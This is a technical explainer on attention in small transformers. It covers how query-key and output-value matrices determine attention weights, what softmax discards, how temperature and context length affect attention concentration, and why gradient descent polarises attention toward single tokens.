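# Reading attention in small transformers: softmax weights and the query-key matrices behind them

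## How an attention head computes its weights

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, usually a text, and makes predictions about it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most language models today are variants that predict the next word. The central operation in a transformer is attention. For each position in the text, a component called an attention head computes a set of weights over the positions it may draw on, then uses those weights to average information from them. The weights are positive and sum to one, so they are easy to show as a heat map over the words. Vaswani and colleagues printed such maps and remarked that many heads appeared to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentences.

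A heat map of attention weights doesn't show how the head computed them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a network's learned numbers into an algorithm that people can follow, so they also study the matrices used to compute the weights.

### Tokens, the residual stream and layers

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix maps each token to a vector with $d_{\text{model}}$ coordinates. In a small model, $d_{\text{model}}$ may be 768.

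The model keeps one vector per token position and adds to it layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. The stream itself does no processing. A layer "reads" from it by multiplying the vector by a learned matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a result back in. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns each position's vector into one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and the logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

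A standard layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, that processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions.

"Small transformer" here means a model with one to four layers, often without feed-forward blocks. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues are attention-only, with at most two layers and typically 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, for a total of 768. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model at the upper end of this range, with four layers, feed-forward blocks and 67 million parameters. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026) uses "small" more broadly, for GPT-like models of four, six and eight layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3.

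Leaving out the feed-forward blocks is a drastic cut, as Elhage and colleagues admit, since those blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. But without them, softmax and a normalisation step are the only nonlinear operations in the model, and researchers can multiply out nearly everything else by hand. Researchers still study models without these blocks. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), for instance, concerns a task in which a sentence introduces two people, say John and Mary, and breaks off just as John hands something over, so the model has to supply "Mary" as the recipient. Elhage and colleagues report seeing analogous heads in large models, which is some evidence that the findings carry over, though they expect this approach to explain only a small portion of such a model.

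### One head, step by step

In a text of $n$ tokens, let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector at position $i$, a column of length $d_{\text{model}}$. For a single head, $i$ indexes the query token, whose weights the head is computing, and $j$ indexes a key token, which may receive weight.

The head first multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, each of shape $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{model}}$:

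$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

An attention head gives every token a query, a key and a value, which are three short vectors of length $d_{\text{head}}$. The head uses the query and key only to compute weights. The value holds the information the head passes along if the token receives weight.

Next comes the attention score, a single number for each pair of tokens:

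$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ keeps the dot products in a reasonable range. If the coordinates of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$, so with 64 dimensions a typical dot product would have magnitude about 8. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ brings that back to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without the division, large dot products would push softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish, leaving little signal for training.

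The model learns by predicting the next token, so a head that could attend to later positions could copy the answer. To prevent this, the head sets $s_{ij} = -\infty$ wherever $j > i$ before applying softmax. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes this causal mask as a matrix $M$ added to the scores, which has the same effect.

Softmax then turns each query's scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

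Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, masked positions get a weight of exactly zero. The $n \times n$ table $A$ of all these weights is the head's attention pattern. Row $i$ holds the weights for query token $i$, which sum to one, and the mask makes every entry above the diagonal zero. Token $i$ "attends to" token $j$ when $A_{ij}$ is large.

What remains is the averaging. The head takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$ of shape $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{head}}$, which brings the result back to the size of the residual stream:

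$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

The model adds $h_i$ to $x_i$, together with the outputs of the other heads in the layer. (In the original description the model stacks the vectors $r_i$ of all heads and multiplies the stack by one big output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives the same sum, so each head makes its own separate addition to the stream.)

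In a made-up example with $d_{\text{head}} = 4$, the third token of a text has the query $(2, 0, 1, 1)$, and the first three tokens have the keys $(2, 0, 0, 0)$, $(0, 3, 1, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A fourth token would get a weight of 0 whatever its key, because causal masking excludes later tokens. The head's output at position 3 is then $W_O(0.67\,v_1 + 0.24\,v_2 + 0.09\,v_3)$.

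The shapes, with the sizes they take in a toy model of 12 heads:

| Symbol | Shape | Size in the toy model | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_i$ | $d_{\text{model}}$ | 768 | residual stream at position $i$ |
| $W_Q, W_K, W_V$ | $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ | 64 × 768 | produce query, key and value |
| $q_i, k_j, v_j$ | $d_{\text{head}}$ | 64 | query, key and value |
| $s$ and $A$ | $n \times n$ | depends on the text | scores and weights |
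| $W_O$ | $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{head}}$ | 768 × 64 | returns the average to the stream |
| $W_{QK}, W_{OV}$ | $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ | 768 × 768 | the two products defined below |

These formulas leave out position encoding, normalisation and bias terms. Apart from the mask, nothing in the formulas depends on word order, so a model must encode position separately. Vaswani and colleagues add position vectors to the embeddings, while the toy models of Elhage and colleagues add them just before the multiplication by $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which keeps position out of the residual stream. Many models also normalise the input each layer takes from the residual stream. Most of this normalisation is a fixed linear step that can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, but the rest is a scaling factor that varies from token to token. Researchers can also fold in bias terms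 by adding a coordinate that always equals one.

### Where to look and what to write

The query and key never appear except in a dot product with each other, so one can substitute their definitions and drop them:

$$q_i^\top k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, x_j$$

The product in the middle is the query-key matrix:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

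It takes two residual-stream vectors and gives their score directly. The same substitution on the other side of the head gives the output-value matrix:

$$W_{OV} = W_O W_V, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Both are large square matrices of low rank. In the toy model, $W_{QK}$ has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, but its rank is at most 64 because each query and key has only 64 entries. So at least 704 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have no influence on the score from the query side, and the same is true on the key side. These products are used only for analysis, because running a model with them would waste a lot of computation.

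This rewriting shows that a head does two separable jobs. $W_{QK}$ and the residual stream determine the whole attention pattern, independently of $W_{OV}$. $W_{OV}$ determines what the head writes once a token has received weight. If two query tokens give the same weight to the same key token, that key token adds exactly the same vector to both.

Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment to show that the separation is real. In it, we run an attention-only model on a text, record every attention pattern, and then run the model again with those patterns held fixed. Normalisation aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because computing the patterns was the only nonlinear step.

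The split between $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ causes the model to make certain mistakes. Suppose a one-layer model uses a single head to predict the last word of "keep … in mind" and of "keep … at bay". $W_{QK}$ can make both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and $W_{OV}$ can make an attended "keep" raise the probability of "mind" and of "bay". But $W_{OV}$ does not take the query token as input, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

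Within a single head, the attention weights are independent of the output-value matrix. This independence fails across layers, because the $x_i$ and $x_j$ that a second-layer head compares already contain what the first-layer heads added through their own output-value matrices.

### Differences between papers

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, write token vectors as columns, as above. Vaswani and colleagues write them as rows, so their query matrix is $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{head}}$, the transpose of $W_Q$, and their table of dot products is $QK^\top$. In their notation, the query-key matrix would be $W^Q (W^K)^\top$. Its entries are the same, but the matrices in a formula copied from one paper into the code of another may need to be transposed.

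In this report, "score" always means the number before softmax and "weight" means the number after it, as in the tutorial *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026). *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) instead uses both words for the output of softmax. Lee and colleagues call scores "attention logits", a term that is easy to confuse with the logits that a model computes for the next token.

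### Why heads are hard to read

Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to, but not why. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, some lines later, "Harry" again. In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads, which they named induction heads, that put their weight on "Potter" at the second "Harry". This happens because a first-layer head has already written into the vector at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry", and the second-layer head matches the current token against that information. Someone who saw only the weights would probably conclude that the head had learned an association between the two names. To test this, Elhage and colleagues fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where no learned association could help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

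The score doesn't help much by itself either. Lee and colleagues point out that a dot product returns one number, so it doesn't show how the two tokens interact. Listing the 64 products that add up to the score wouldn't solve this, because the individual coordinates of a query or key have no fixed meaning. A model can change $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together in many ways without changing any score.

The reason for a weight must lie in $W_{QK}$ and the two vectors it compares, but the matrix is hard to interpret. It is dense, with nearly all of its 589,824 entries nonzero, and its rows and columns have no labels. An attention pattern is readable because each row and column belongs to a token, whereas the rows and columns of $W_{QK}$ belong to coordinates of the residual stream. An individual coordinate has no particular meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, one could rotate the whole stream,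 along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis. (Strictly, it has a slight one, according to *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, because the usual training algorithm and the rounding of numbers in a computer both treat the coordinate axes as special.) More generally, Bushnaq and colleagues note that a network's parameters form one long vector with no obvious decomposition into parts, and that candidates such as neurons, heads or layers do not always match single computations that a person can interpret.

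Features would make better labels. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is Python code" or "this token ends the phrase Eiffel Tower", though the *Explainer & Glossary* calls the notion fuzzy. The usual hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that a vector's component along that direction gives the feature's strength.

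With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 768 dimensions in the residual stream, a model can hardly avoid superposition, which means storing more features than a space has dimensions. Some feature directions must then overlap, so measuring along one also picks up part of the others. This prevents a rotation from turning $W_{QK}$ into a table with one feature per row and column. Such a table would require every feature's direction to be at right angles to all the others, which is possible only with at most 768 features. The space inside a head is even smaller, since each query and key has only 64 dimensions.

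## What softmax keeps and discards of the scores

Most people look at attention weights, which softmax computes from the scores that $W_{QK}$ produces. Two quite different rows of scores can give the same row of weights, so working back from a heat map to the matrix requires knowing what softmax discards.

### Score gaps and weight ratios

Take one query $i$ and two keys $j$ and $k$. Their weights have the same denominator, so it cancels when one divides them:

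$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = e^{s_{ij}-s_{ik}}, \qquad \log\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij}-s_{ik}$$

All logarithms here are natural. The difference on the right is the score gap. A gap of 1 makes one weight about 2.7 times the other, and a gap of 3 makes it about 20 times. No other token affects this ratio. Adding a third token with a huge score shrinks both weights by the same factor. Likewise, masking a token and recomputing softmax divides the remaining weights by their sum.

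Adding a constant $c$ to all of a query's scores changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_{ij}}}{e^c \sum_m e^{s_{im}}} = A_{ij}$$

So the scores (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) give identical weights. With $Z_i$ for the denominator of softmax, the same fact reads

$$\log A_{ij} = s_{ij} - \log Z_i$$

The log of each attention weight is its score minus a constant shared by the whole row. The differences between a query's scores can therefore be recovered from the weights alone, but softmax discards one number per query, the scores' overall level.

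Raw scores are not comparable between queries, because softmax removes any constant added to a whole row. Suppose a key has a score of 5 for two different queries, and there is only one other key. If the other key scores 0 for the first query and 9 for the second, the first key's weight is 0.993 for the first query and 0.018 for the second. In a heat map of raw scores, a row can also look bright from end to end only because of such a constant. (Some parts of $W_{QK}$ contribute nothing else, as the section on what the matrices leave free explains.) Differences between scores within a row can be compared across queries. If key $j$ scores 3 higher than key $k$ for one query and 1 higher for another, the two heat-map rows really do differ in that respect.

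### Scale, temperature and entropy

Softmax cancels a constant added to the scores, but not a factor that multiplies them. The table starts from the scores (2, 1, 0, −1) and multiplies all four by the same number:

| Multiplier | Weights | First weight ÷ second | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.455, 0.276, 0.167, 0.102 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 2.7 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.865, 0.117, 0.016, 0.002 | 7.4 | 0.46 |
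| 4 | 0.982, 0.018, 0.0003, 0.000006 | 55 | 0.09 |

The tokens are in the same order in every line. Only the contrast between their weights changes, and it changes fast because doubling the gaps between scores squares the ratios between weights.

The last column holds the entropy of the weights, the usual measure of how widely a head spreads its attention:

$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij} \log A_{ij}$$

The entropy of the attention weights is zero when one token has all the weight and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally, so with four tokens it cannot exceed $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Its exponential is easier to picture because it can be read as an effective number of tokens. For the four rows of the table, that number is 3.5, 2.6, 1.6 and 1.1.

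The multiplier on the scores is called the inverse temperature, a name from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in a state of a given energy. A temperature of ½ doubles the scores. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) includes a proof that the entropy of the weights always falls as the temperature falls, unless all the scores are equal.

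*Kuramoto Attention* (Nunley, 2026) restates the standard identity that softmax weights are the best compromise between matching the query and staying spread out. In the notation used here, they are the unique weights that maximise the average score plus the temperature times the entropy, so the temperature sets how much entropy counts relative to the score. For the second line of the table, where the temperature is 1, the average score is 1.49 and the entropy is 0.95, for a total of 2.44. Putting all the weight on the first token would give a lower total of 2 + 0 = 2, and sharing it equally would give 0.5 + 1.39 = 1.89.

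The division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ in the definition of the score is also a temperature. In a head with 64 dimensions, the plain dot products must differ by 8 to produce a score gap of 1. Doubling $W_Q$ has exactly the same effect on the weights as halving the temperature. A head can therefore get its sharpness from large entries in $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and this is the only source when the input vectors have limited length. Veličković and colleagues make this precise by bounding the spread of a query's scores, meaning the highest minus the lowest. The spread is at most twice the product of four numbers: the greatest factor by which $W_Q$ can stretch a vector, the same factor for $W_K$, the length of the query token's vector, and the length of the longest key token's vector.

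### Why long texts flatten the weights

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ corrects for the dimension of the head. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, points out that this fixed factor does not correct for the number of tokens, which affects the weights even when no score changes.

Suppose one key leads $n-1$ rivals, all with equal scores, by a gap $g$. Dividing the numerator and denominator of softmax by the leader's exponential gives its weight:

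$$A_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-g}}$$

When one key scores 5 above each of the others, its weight is 0.94 among 10 tokens, 0.60 among 100, 0.13 among 1,000 and 0.015 among 10,000. In every case, its weight is 148 times that of any other key. A weight of 0.13 in a long text can therefore belong to a key that scores far above the rest.

How large a gap does a head need in order to concentrate? If the leader is ahead of every rival by at least $g$, no rival can have a weight above $e^{-g}$, so together the rivals have at most $(n-1)e^{-g}$. Requiring this to be no more than $d$ gives a sufficient condition for the leader to have a weight of at least $1-d$:

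$$g \ge \log\frac{n-1}{d}$$

For a weight of 0.9, this comes to 4.5 among 10 tokens, 9.2 among 1,000 and 13.8 among 100,000. Every doubling of the text adds about 0.7. (With equal rivals the exact requirement is smaller by $-\log(1-d)$, which is only 0.1 here.)

Real rivals are not equal, and the close ones matter most. Imagine a text of 1,000 tokens in which 10 rivals trail the leader by 2 and the other 989 trail it by 8. The leader has a weight of 0.37. The ten close rivals have 0.50 between them, and the 989 distant ones only 0.12. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, therefore describe a row of scores by a counting function $N(t)$, the number of keys within a distance $t$ of the highest score, with the leader itself included. From it they compute

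$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

In the limit of long texts, the theorem shows that the two largest weights become indistinguishable if the inverse temperature becomes vanishingly small compared with $\Lambda$, and that the entropy goes to zero if it becomes much larger than $\Lambda$. In the example, the close rivals give $\log 11 / 2 \approx 1.2$ and the whole text gives $\log 1000 / 8 \approx 0.86$, so the close rivals determine $\Lambda$. With $n-1$ equal rivals at a gap $g$, $\Lambda$ is $\log n / g$, matching the simple formula above.

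Veličković and colleagues argue that this flattening is unavoidable in a standard transformer. If all scores lie between two fixed limits a distance $\delta$ apart, then at temperature 1 every weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$, so all the weights go to zero as $n$ grows. A transformer's scores do have fixed limits. Its vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the first layer come from a finite set. An attention head outputs weighted averages, which cannot leave the region that its values span, and a feed-forward block is a continuous function, which maps a closed and bounded region to another. So the queries and keys in every layer, and their dot products, stay within bounds that do not depend on the length of the text. In every head that attends over the whole text, every weight therefore falls below any given threshold once the text is long enough.

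"Sufficiently many" can be a very large number, though. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of code to two of Google's Gemma models and found that the spread of the scores averaged 5.7 in the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.8 in those of Gemma 7B. A head with a spread of 5.7 cannot give any of 4,000 tokens more than about 7 percent of its attention. But the widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.8, and at that spread the upper bound $e^{\delta}/n$ stays above 1, and so rules nothing out, until the text passes 2.6 million tokens. In Gemma 7B the widest spread was 32.7. So the theorem constrains the typical head at ordinary lengths but has little bearing on the sharpest heads, which are often the ones that researchers study.

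Their toy experiment shows the flattening in a model small enough to inspect. They trained a single attention head, with feed-forward networks before and after it, to find the largest item in a set of at most 16 and report one of its properties. It was right 98.6 percent of the time with 16 items, 81.3 percent with 256, 53.8 percent with 1,024 and 12.4 percent with 16,384, and the heat maps became more uniform as the sets grew. They then lowered the temperature at test time by an amount that depended on the entropy of each row. This raised accuracy to 57.7 percent with 1,024 items and 14.0 percent with 16,384. I think the gain is small because a large set contains many items almost as large as the largest, and the head sometimes gives one of those the highest score. Changing the temperature can't correct this error because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

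Both effects occur in trained language models. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, gave four models questions that depended on a single fact and surrounded that fact with up to about 4,000 tokens of background text. The added text reduced the total weight on the fact's tokens, as the length formula predicts. It also lowered those tokens' rank, which the formula does not predict, because their rank falls only when some of the added tokens score higher.

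In another experiment, Mudarisov and colleagues kept only the highest-weighted tokens at every head and query, and measured how many a model needs for its prediction loss to stay within 5 percent of the original. The number rose as they lengthened the text from 256 to 2,048 tokens, but more slowly than the text length. When they rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one again, models often needed substantially fewer tokens, so some of the tokens needed earlier had probably helped by adding to the total weight rather than by supplying information.

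### Scaling the scores with length

If the gap a head needs grows like $\log n$, an obvious remedy is to multiply the scores by $\log n$. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposed this early on and tested it in machine translation. The scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and then translated longer ones.

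Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies the scores by $c \log n$, where $c$ is a number that each head learns. A gap $g$ becomes $c\,g \log n$, and the leader's weight among equal rivals becomes

$$A_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,n^{-cg}}$$

As the text grows, this weight goes to 1 if $g$ is greater than $1/c$ and to 0 if $g$ is smaller, so the threshold for a clear lead is the same at any length. With $c = 0.43$ the threshold is about 2.3, and the gap of 5 that gave a weight of 0.13 among 1,000 tokens now gives one above 0.999.

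Nakanishi trained language models of 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, then tested whether they could retrieve a seven-digit number hidden in much longer texts. The model with scaled scores still did so fairly reliably at about ten times the training length, where the standard model failed. In an 8,000-token text, every head of the standard model gave the number negligible weight or none. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of scaling, because Nakanishi also changed the models' rotary position embedding, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys. One of its settings was changed by a factor of 50 before these tests, without further training, and this alone harmed the standard model even on short texts. But *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports a separate comparison in which the same scaling improved retrieval from long texts under almost every method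 of position encoding.

In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive the $\log n$ factor for a simplified model in which the query and key matrices are the identity and all tokens are equally similar to each other. Each token's score with itself then exceeds its scores with the others by a constant, so the multiplier has to grow in proportion to $\log n$. Below a critical multiple of $\log n$ the weights become uniform, and above it each token attends only to itself. They find the same order of scaling in most methods already in use, except YaRN, a method for extending a model to longer texts, whose scaling amounts to $(\log n)^2$.

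The factor by which scores must be multiplied to keep attention on the best match in a longer text depends on how the competing scores are distributed. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average. That gap widens as the text grows, so a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$ is enough. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, assume instead that the keys point in random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions. A longer text then contains more keys that point almost exactly where the query does, so the top scores are closer together, and separating them takes a factor of $n^{2/(d-1)}$. In five dimensions that is $\sqrt{n}$, which grows far faster than any logarithm. Bruno and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the derivation of $\log n$, see no conflict between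 these results because they assume different score distributions.

Hayase and Karakida looked for the best power of $\log n$ in two trained models. In a 124-million-parameter GPT that learned a separate multiplier for each context length, the multipliers fitted a power of 0.4 to 0.5. In Qwen-7B-Chat, which they ran on texts longer than those it was trained for, predictions were best at a power of 2 to 2.5. Neither result supports $\log n$ as a universal rule, but I would not rely on the exact numbers, because the two experiments measure different things and the first fit covers only lengths from 64 to 1,024, over which $\log n$ grows by two thirds. Nakanishi had fitted similar multipliers with $\log n$ plus a constant, which can be hard to tell from a lower power of $\log n$ over so short a range.

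*Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) multiplies the scores by a factor and also adds a shift. The shift depends on position, so it changes the gaps between scores. A shift that was the same for every key would not change the weights. The paper reports that models with this change can handle texts at least 16 times as long as those they trained on.

### Saturation

The effect of a small change in a score follows from the log-weights. Let $a$ be one row of the attention pattern, written as a column, and $s$ the row of scores behind it. Since $\log a_j = s_j - \log Z$, and the derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $s_k$ is $a_k$,

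$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_k} = a_j(\delta_{jk} - a_k), \qquad J = \operatorname{diag}(a) - a a^\top$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. This matrix of derivatives is the softmax Jacobian. (Texts that use $s$ for the output of softmax write it as $\operatorname{diag}(s) - ss^\top$.) Each of its rows sums to zero, which is the shift invariance again: raising all scores together moves nothing.

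For the weights (0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032), the first row of the Jacobian is about (0.229, −0.153, −0.056, −0.021). The matrix is symmetric, so this row also shows how the first token's score affects every weight. Raising that score by 0.1 adds about 0.023 to the first token's weight, and the other tokens lose weight in proportion to their existing weights. Quadrupling all the scores reduces the first entry from 0.229 to 0.018.

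The diagonal entry $a_j(1-a_j)$ of the softmax Jacobian peaks at ¼ when the weight is one half and falls to zero as the weight approaches 0 or 1. When one token has nearly all the weight, every entry of the matrix is close to zero, and the row is saturated. With two tokens, widening the score gap from 0 to 5 raises the higher-scoring token's weight from 0.5 to 0.993, while widening it from 10 to 15 raises the weight by less than 0.00005. If a change to the model has no visible effect on a saturated pattern, the scores may still have changed considerably, for example by the gap shrinking from 15 to 10.

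Saturation also affects training, because gradients reach the scores through this Jacobian. Veličković and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why the spreads in Gemma are so modest. Once a head is sharp, the gradients are too small to push the lower scores down much further.

A softmax weight can have a small derivative without being saturated. In a uniform row of 1,000 tokens, each weight is 0.001, and its derivative with respect to its own score is also about 0.001 because the weight is so small. Relative to its size, the weight is nearly as responsive as it can be, and raising its score by 1 multiplies it by about 2.7.

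### Scores, log-weights or weights

Weights are the right thing to plot to show what the head averages, because they multiply the values. They are a poor guide to how well the keys with low weights matched the query. Weights of 0.001 and 0.00001 both look black on an ordinary heat map, though their scores differ by 4.6.

Log-weights, computed from a stored attention pattern, make such differences visible. Within a row, differences between log-weights are exactly the score gaps. The main source of error in reading a single log-weight is the term $\log Z_i$, which depends on every key in the row, so an ablation can lower one token's log-weight by raising another token's score. Rounding can also lose information. In 16-bit half precision, a weight more than about 17 log units below 1 becomes exactly zero, and its score gap can no longer be recovered.

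Scores from before softmax are better than attention weights for studying $W_{QK}$ itself, or for seeing how an intervention changed the match between two tokens. A score is linear in the query and linear in the key, so contributions from different parts of the residual stream add up, which they do not do after softmax. Comparing scores between queries first requires removing each row's arbitrary constant, either by subtracting the row's mean or by using only differences between scores in the same row. If the texts differ in length, the difference between a token's score and that of the same competing token is also a fairer comparison than a weight.

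Entropy is useful for summarising thousands of rows, but its interpretation depends on the number of tokens. A value of 2.2 is nearly uniform among 10 tokens, where the maximum is 2.3, but quite concentrated among 1,000, where the maximum is 6.9. Many small weights can also dominate the entropy. If one token has half the weight and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the entropy is 4.1, the same as for an even spread over about 63 tokens. Plotting the largest weight next to the entropy shows such cases.

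## Why training produces concentrated weights

A head usually starts training with small, almost random scores, so its weights are close to uniform. After training, many heads give most of their weight to one or two tokens. This can happen because the task needs information from one particular token, or because gradient descent tends to produce a peak even where a spread-out average would work equally well. It can also happen when no token is relevant, because the weights must still sum to one and the head often puts nearly all of its weight on the first token of the text. These causes can produce identical heat maps, but a peak is evidence that the token mattered to the prediction only when the task needed information from that token.

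### When one token holds the answer

In the "Harry Potter" example, a head that copies the next word has to take it from one position. Any weight on another position mixes a different word into the output, so widening the score gap lowers the loss. For the same reason, a wider gap lowers the loss for the head that Veličković and colleagues trained to find the largest item in a set.

Even such a task rarely determines how sharp the weights must be. The right word only needs a higher logit than the others, and a head that gives the right token half as much weight can write just as much of it if $W_{OV}$ is twice as large. Training determines how much the size of the head's output depends on the weights and how much on $W_{OV}$.

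Early explanations of sharp attention were based on the size of the parameters. A head keeps getting sharper as long as its query and key matrices keep growing. Merrill and colleagues reported in 2021 that the parameter norm of T5, a Google language model, grew roughly with the square root of the number of training steps, and argued that such growth drives softmax towards saturation. In 2023, Tarzanagh and colleagues studied which tokens receive the weight. They proved for a simplified head that gradient descent moves the scores in the direction that separates the selected tokens from the rest by the widest margin. Zhai and colleagues, also in 2023, treated concentration as a problem and linked "entropy collapse", in which the entropy of the weights falls very low, to unstable training. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a later result that the collapse is due to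 the variance of the scores.

### Peaks that the task does not require

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, ask whether training would produce a peak even if nothing in the task called for one. They reduce a head to its last step, with one query and $p$ keys. The scores $s$ are $p$ free numbers and the values $v_1, \dots, v_p$ are free vectors, the columns of a matrix $V$. Training adjusts all of them directly, and the output is

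$$\beta = V\,\mathrm{softmax}(s) = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

where $a$ is the vector of weights. (The paper uses the two letters the other way round, so its model reads $V\sigma(a)$.) The loss depends only on $\beta$. Uniform weights can produce any given $\beta$ if the values average to it, and a single weight of one can produce it if that token's value equals it. Neither has a lower loss than the other, so a preference for peaks must come from the training process.

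The main result concerns a two-class problem in which the output should point along a fixed vector $\beta_*$. The loss is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\langle \beta_*, \beta\rangle})$, the two-class form of the cross-entropy loss that language models are trained on. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which turns the updates into differential equations:

$$\dot V = \gamma\, \beta_* a^\top, \qquad \dot s = \gamma\,\big(\operatorname{diag}(a) - aa^\top\big)V^\top \beta_*, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{1+e^{\langle \beta_*,\beta\rangle}}$$

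The factor $\gamma$ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong class, and the matrix in the second equation is the softmax Jacobian. (Several equations in the paper have a misprinted minus sign. The signs here follow its derivation.)

Only one number per value matters for the loss, namely $u_j = \langle \beta_*, v_j\rangle$, which measures how far the value of token $j$ points in the wanted direction. If $\beta_*$ has length 1, the equations become

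$$\dot u_j = \gamma\, a_j, \qquad \dot s_j = \gamma\, a_j\,(u_j - \bar u), \qquad \bar u = \sum_m a_m u_m$$

A token's score rises if its value is better than the weighted average and falls if it is worse. Its value improves in proportion to its weight. These effects reinforce each other. Suppose three tokens start with equal weights and with $u = (0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$. At first all three values improve at the same rate, but the first score rises and the third falls. Once the weights differ, the first token's value improves fastest, which raises its score further.

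Varre and colleagues compare this with the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, $\dot x_i = x_i(f_i - \bar f)$, in which a type's share $x_i$ of a population grows if its fitness $f_i$ exceeds the population's average $\bar f$. Here $u_j$ corresponds to fitness. The match is inexact because the earlier equation describes a token's score rather than its share, and because a token's fitness increases as its weight grows.

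Their first theorem assumes that all scores start at zero and that no two of the $u_j$ start equal. The tokens then keep their initial order for ever, in both values and weights, and the gap between any two of the $u_j$ keeps widening. The proof follows a pair of tokens $i$ and $j$, where $u_i$ starts higher. With $Z$ for the denominator of softmax,

$$\frac{d}{dt}(u_i - u_j) = \gamma\,(a_i - a_j), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{-s_j} - e^{-s_i}\big) = \frac{\gamma}{Z}\,(u_i - u_j)$$

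The average $\bar u$ cancels out of the second equation. The lead in value makes the lead in score grow, and vice versa, so neither can return to zero. The token that ends up with the weight is therefore the one whose value happened to point closest to the right direction at the start, even if it carried no more information than the others.

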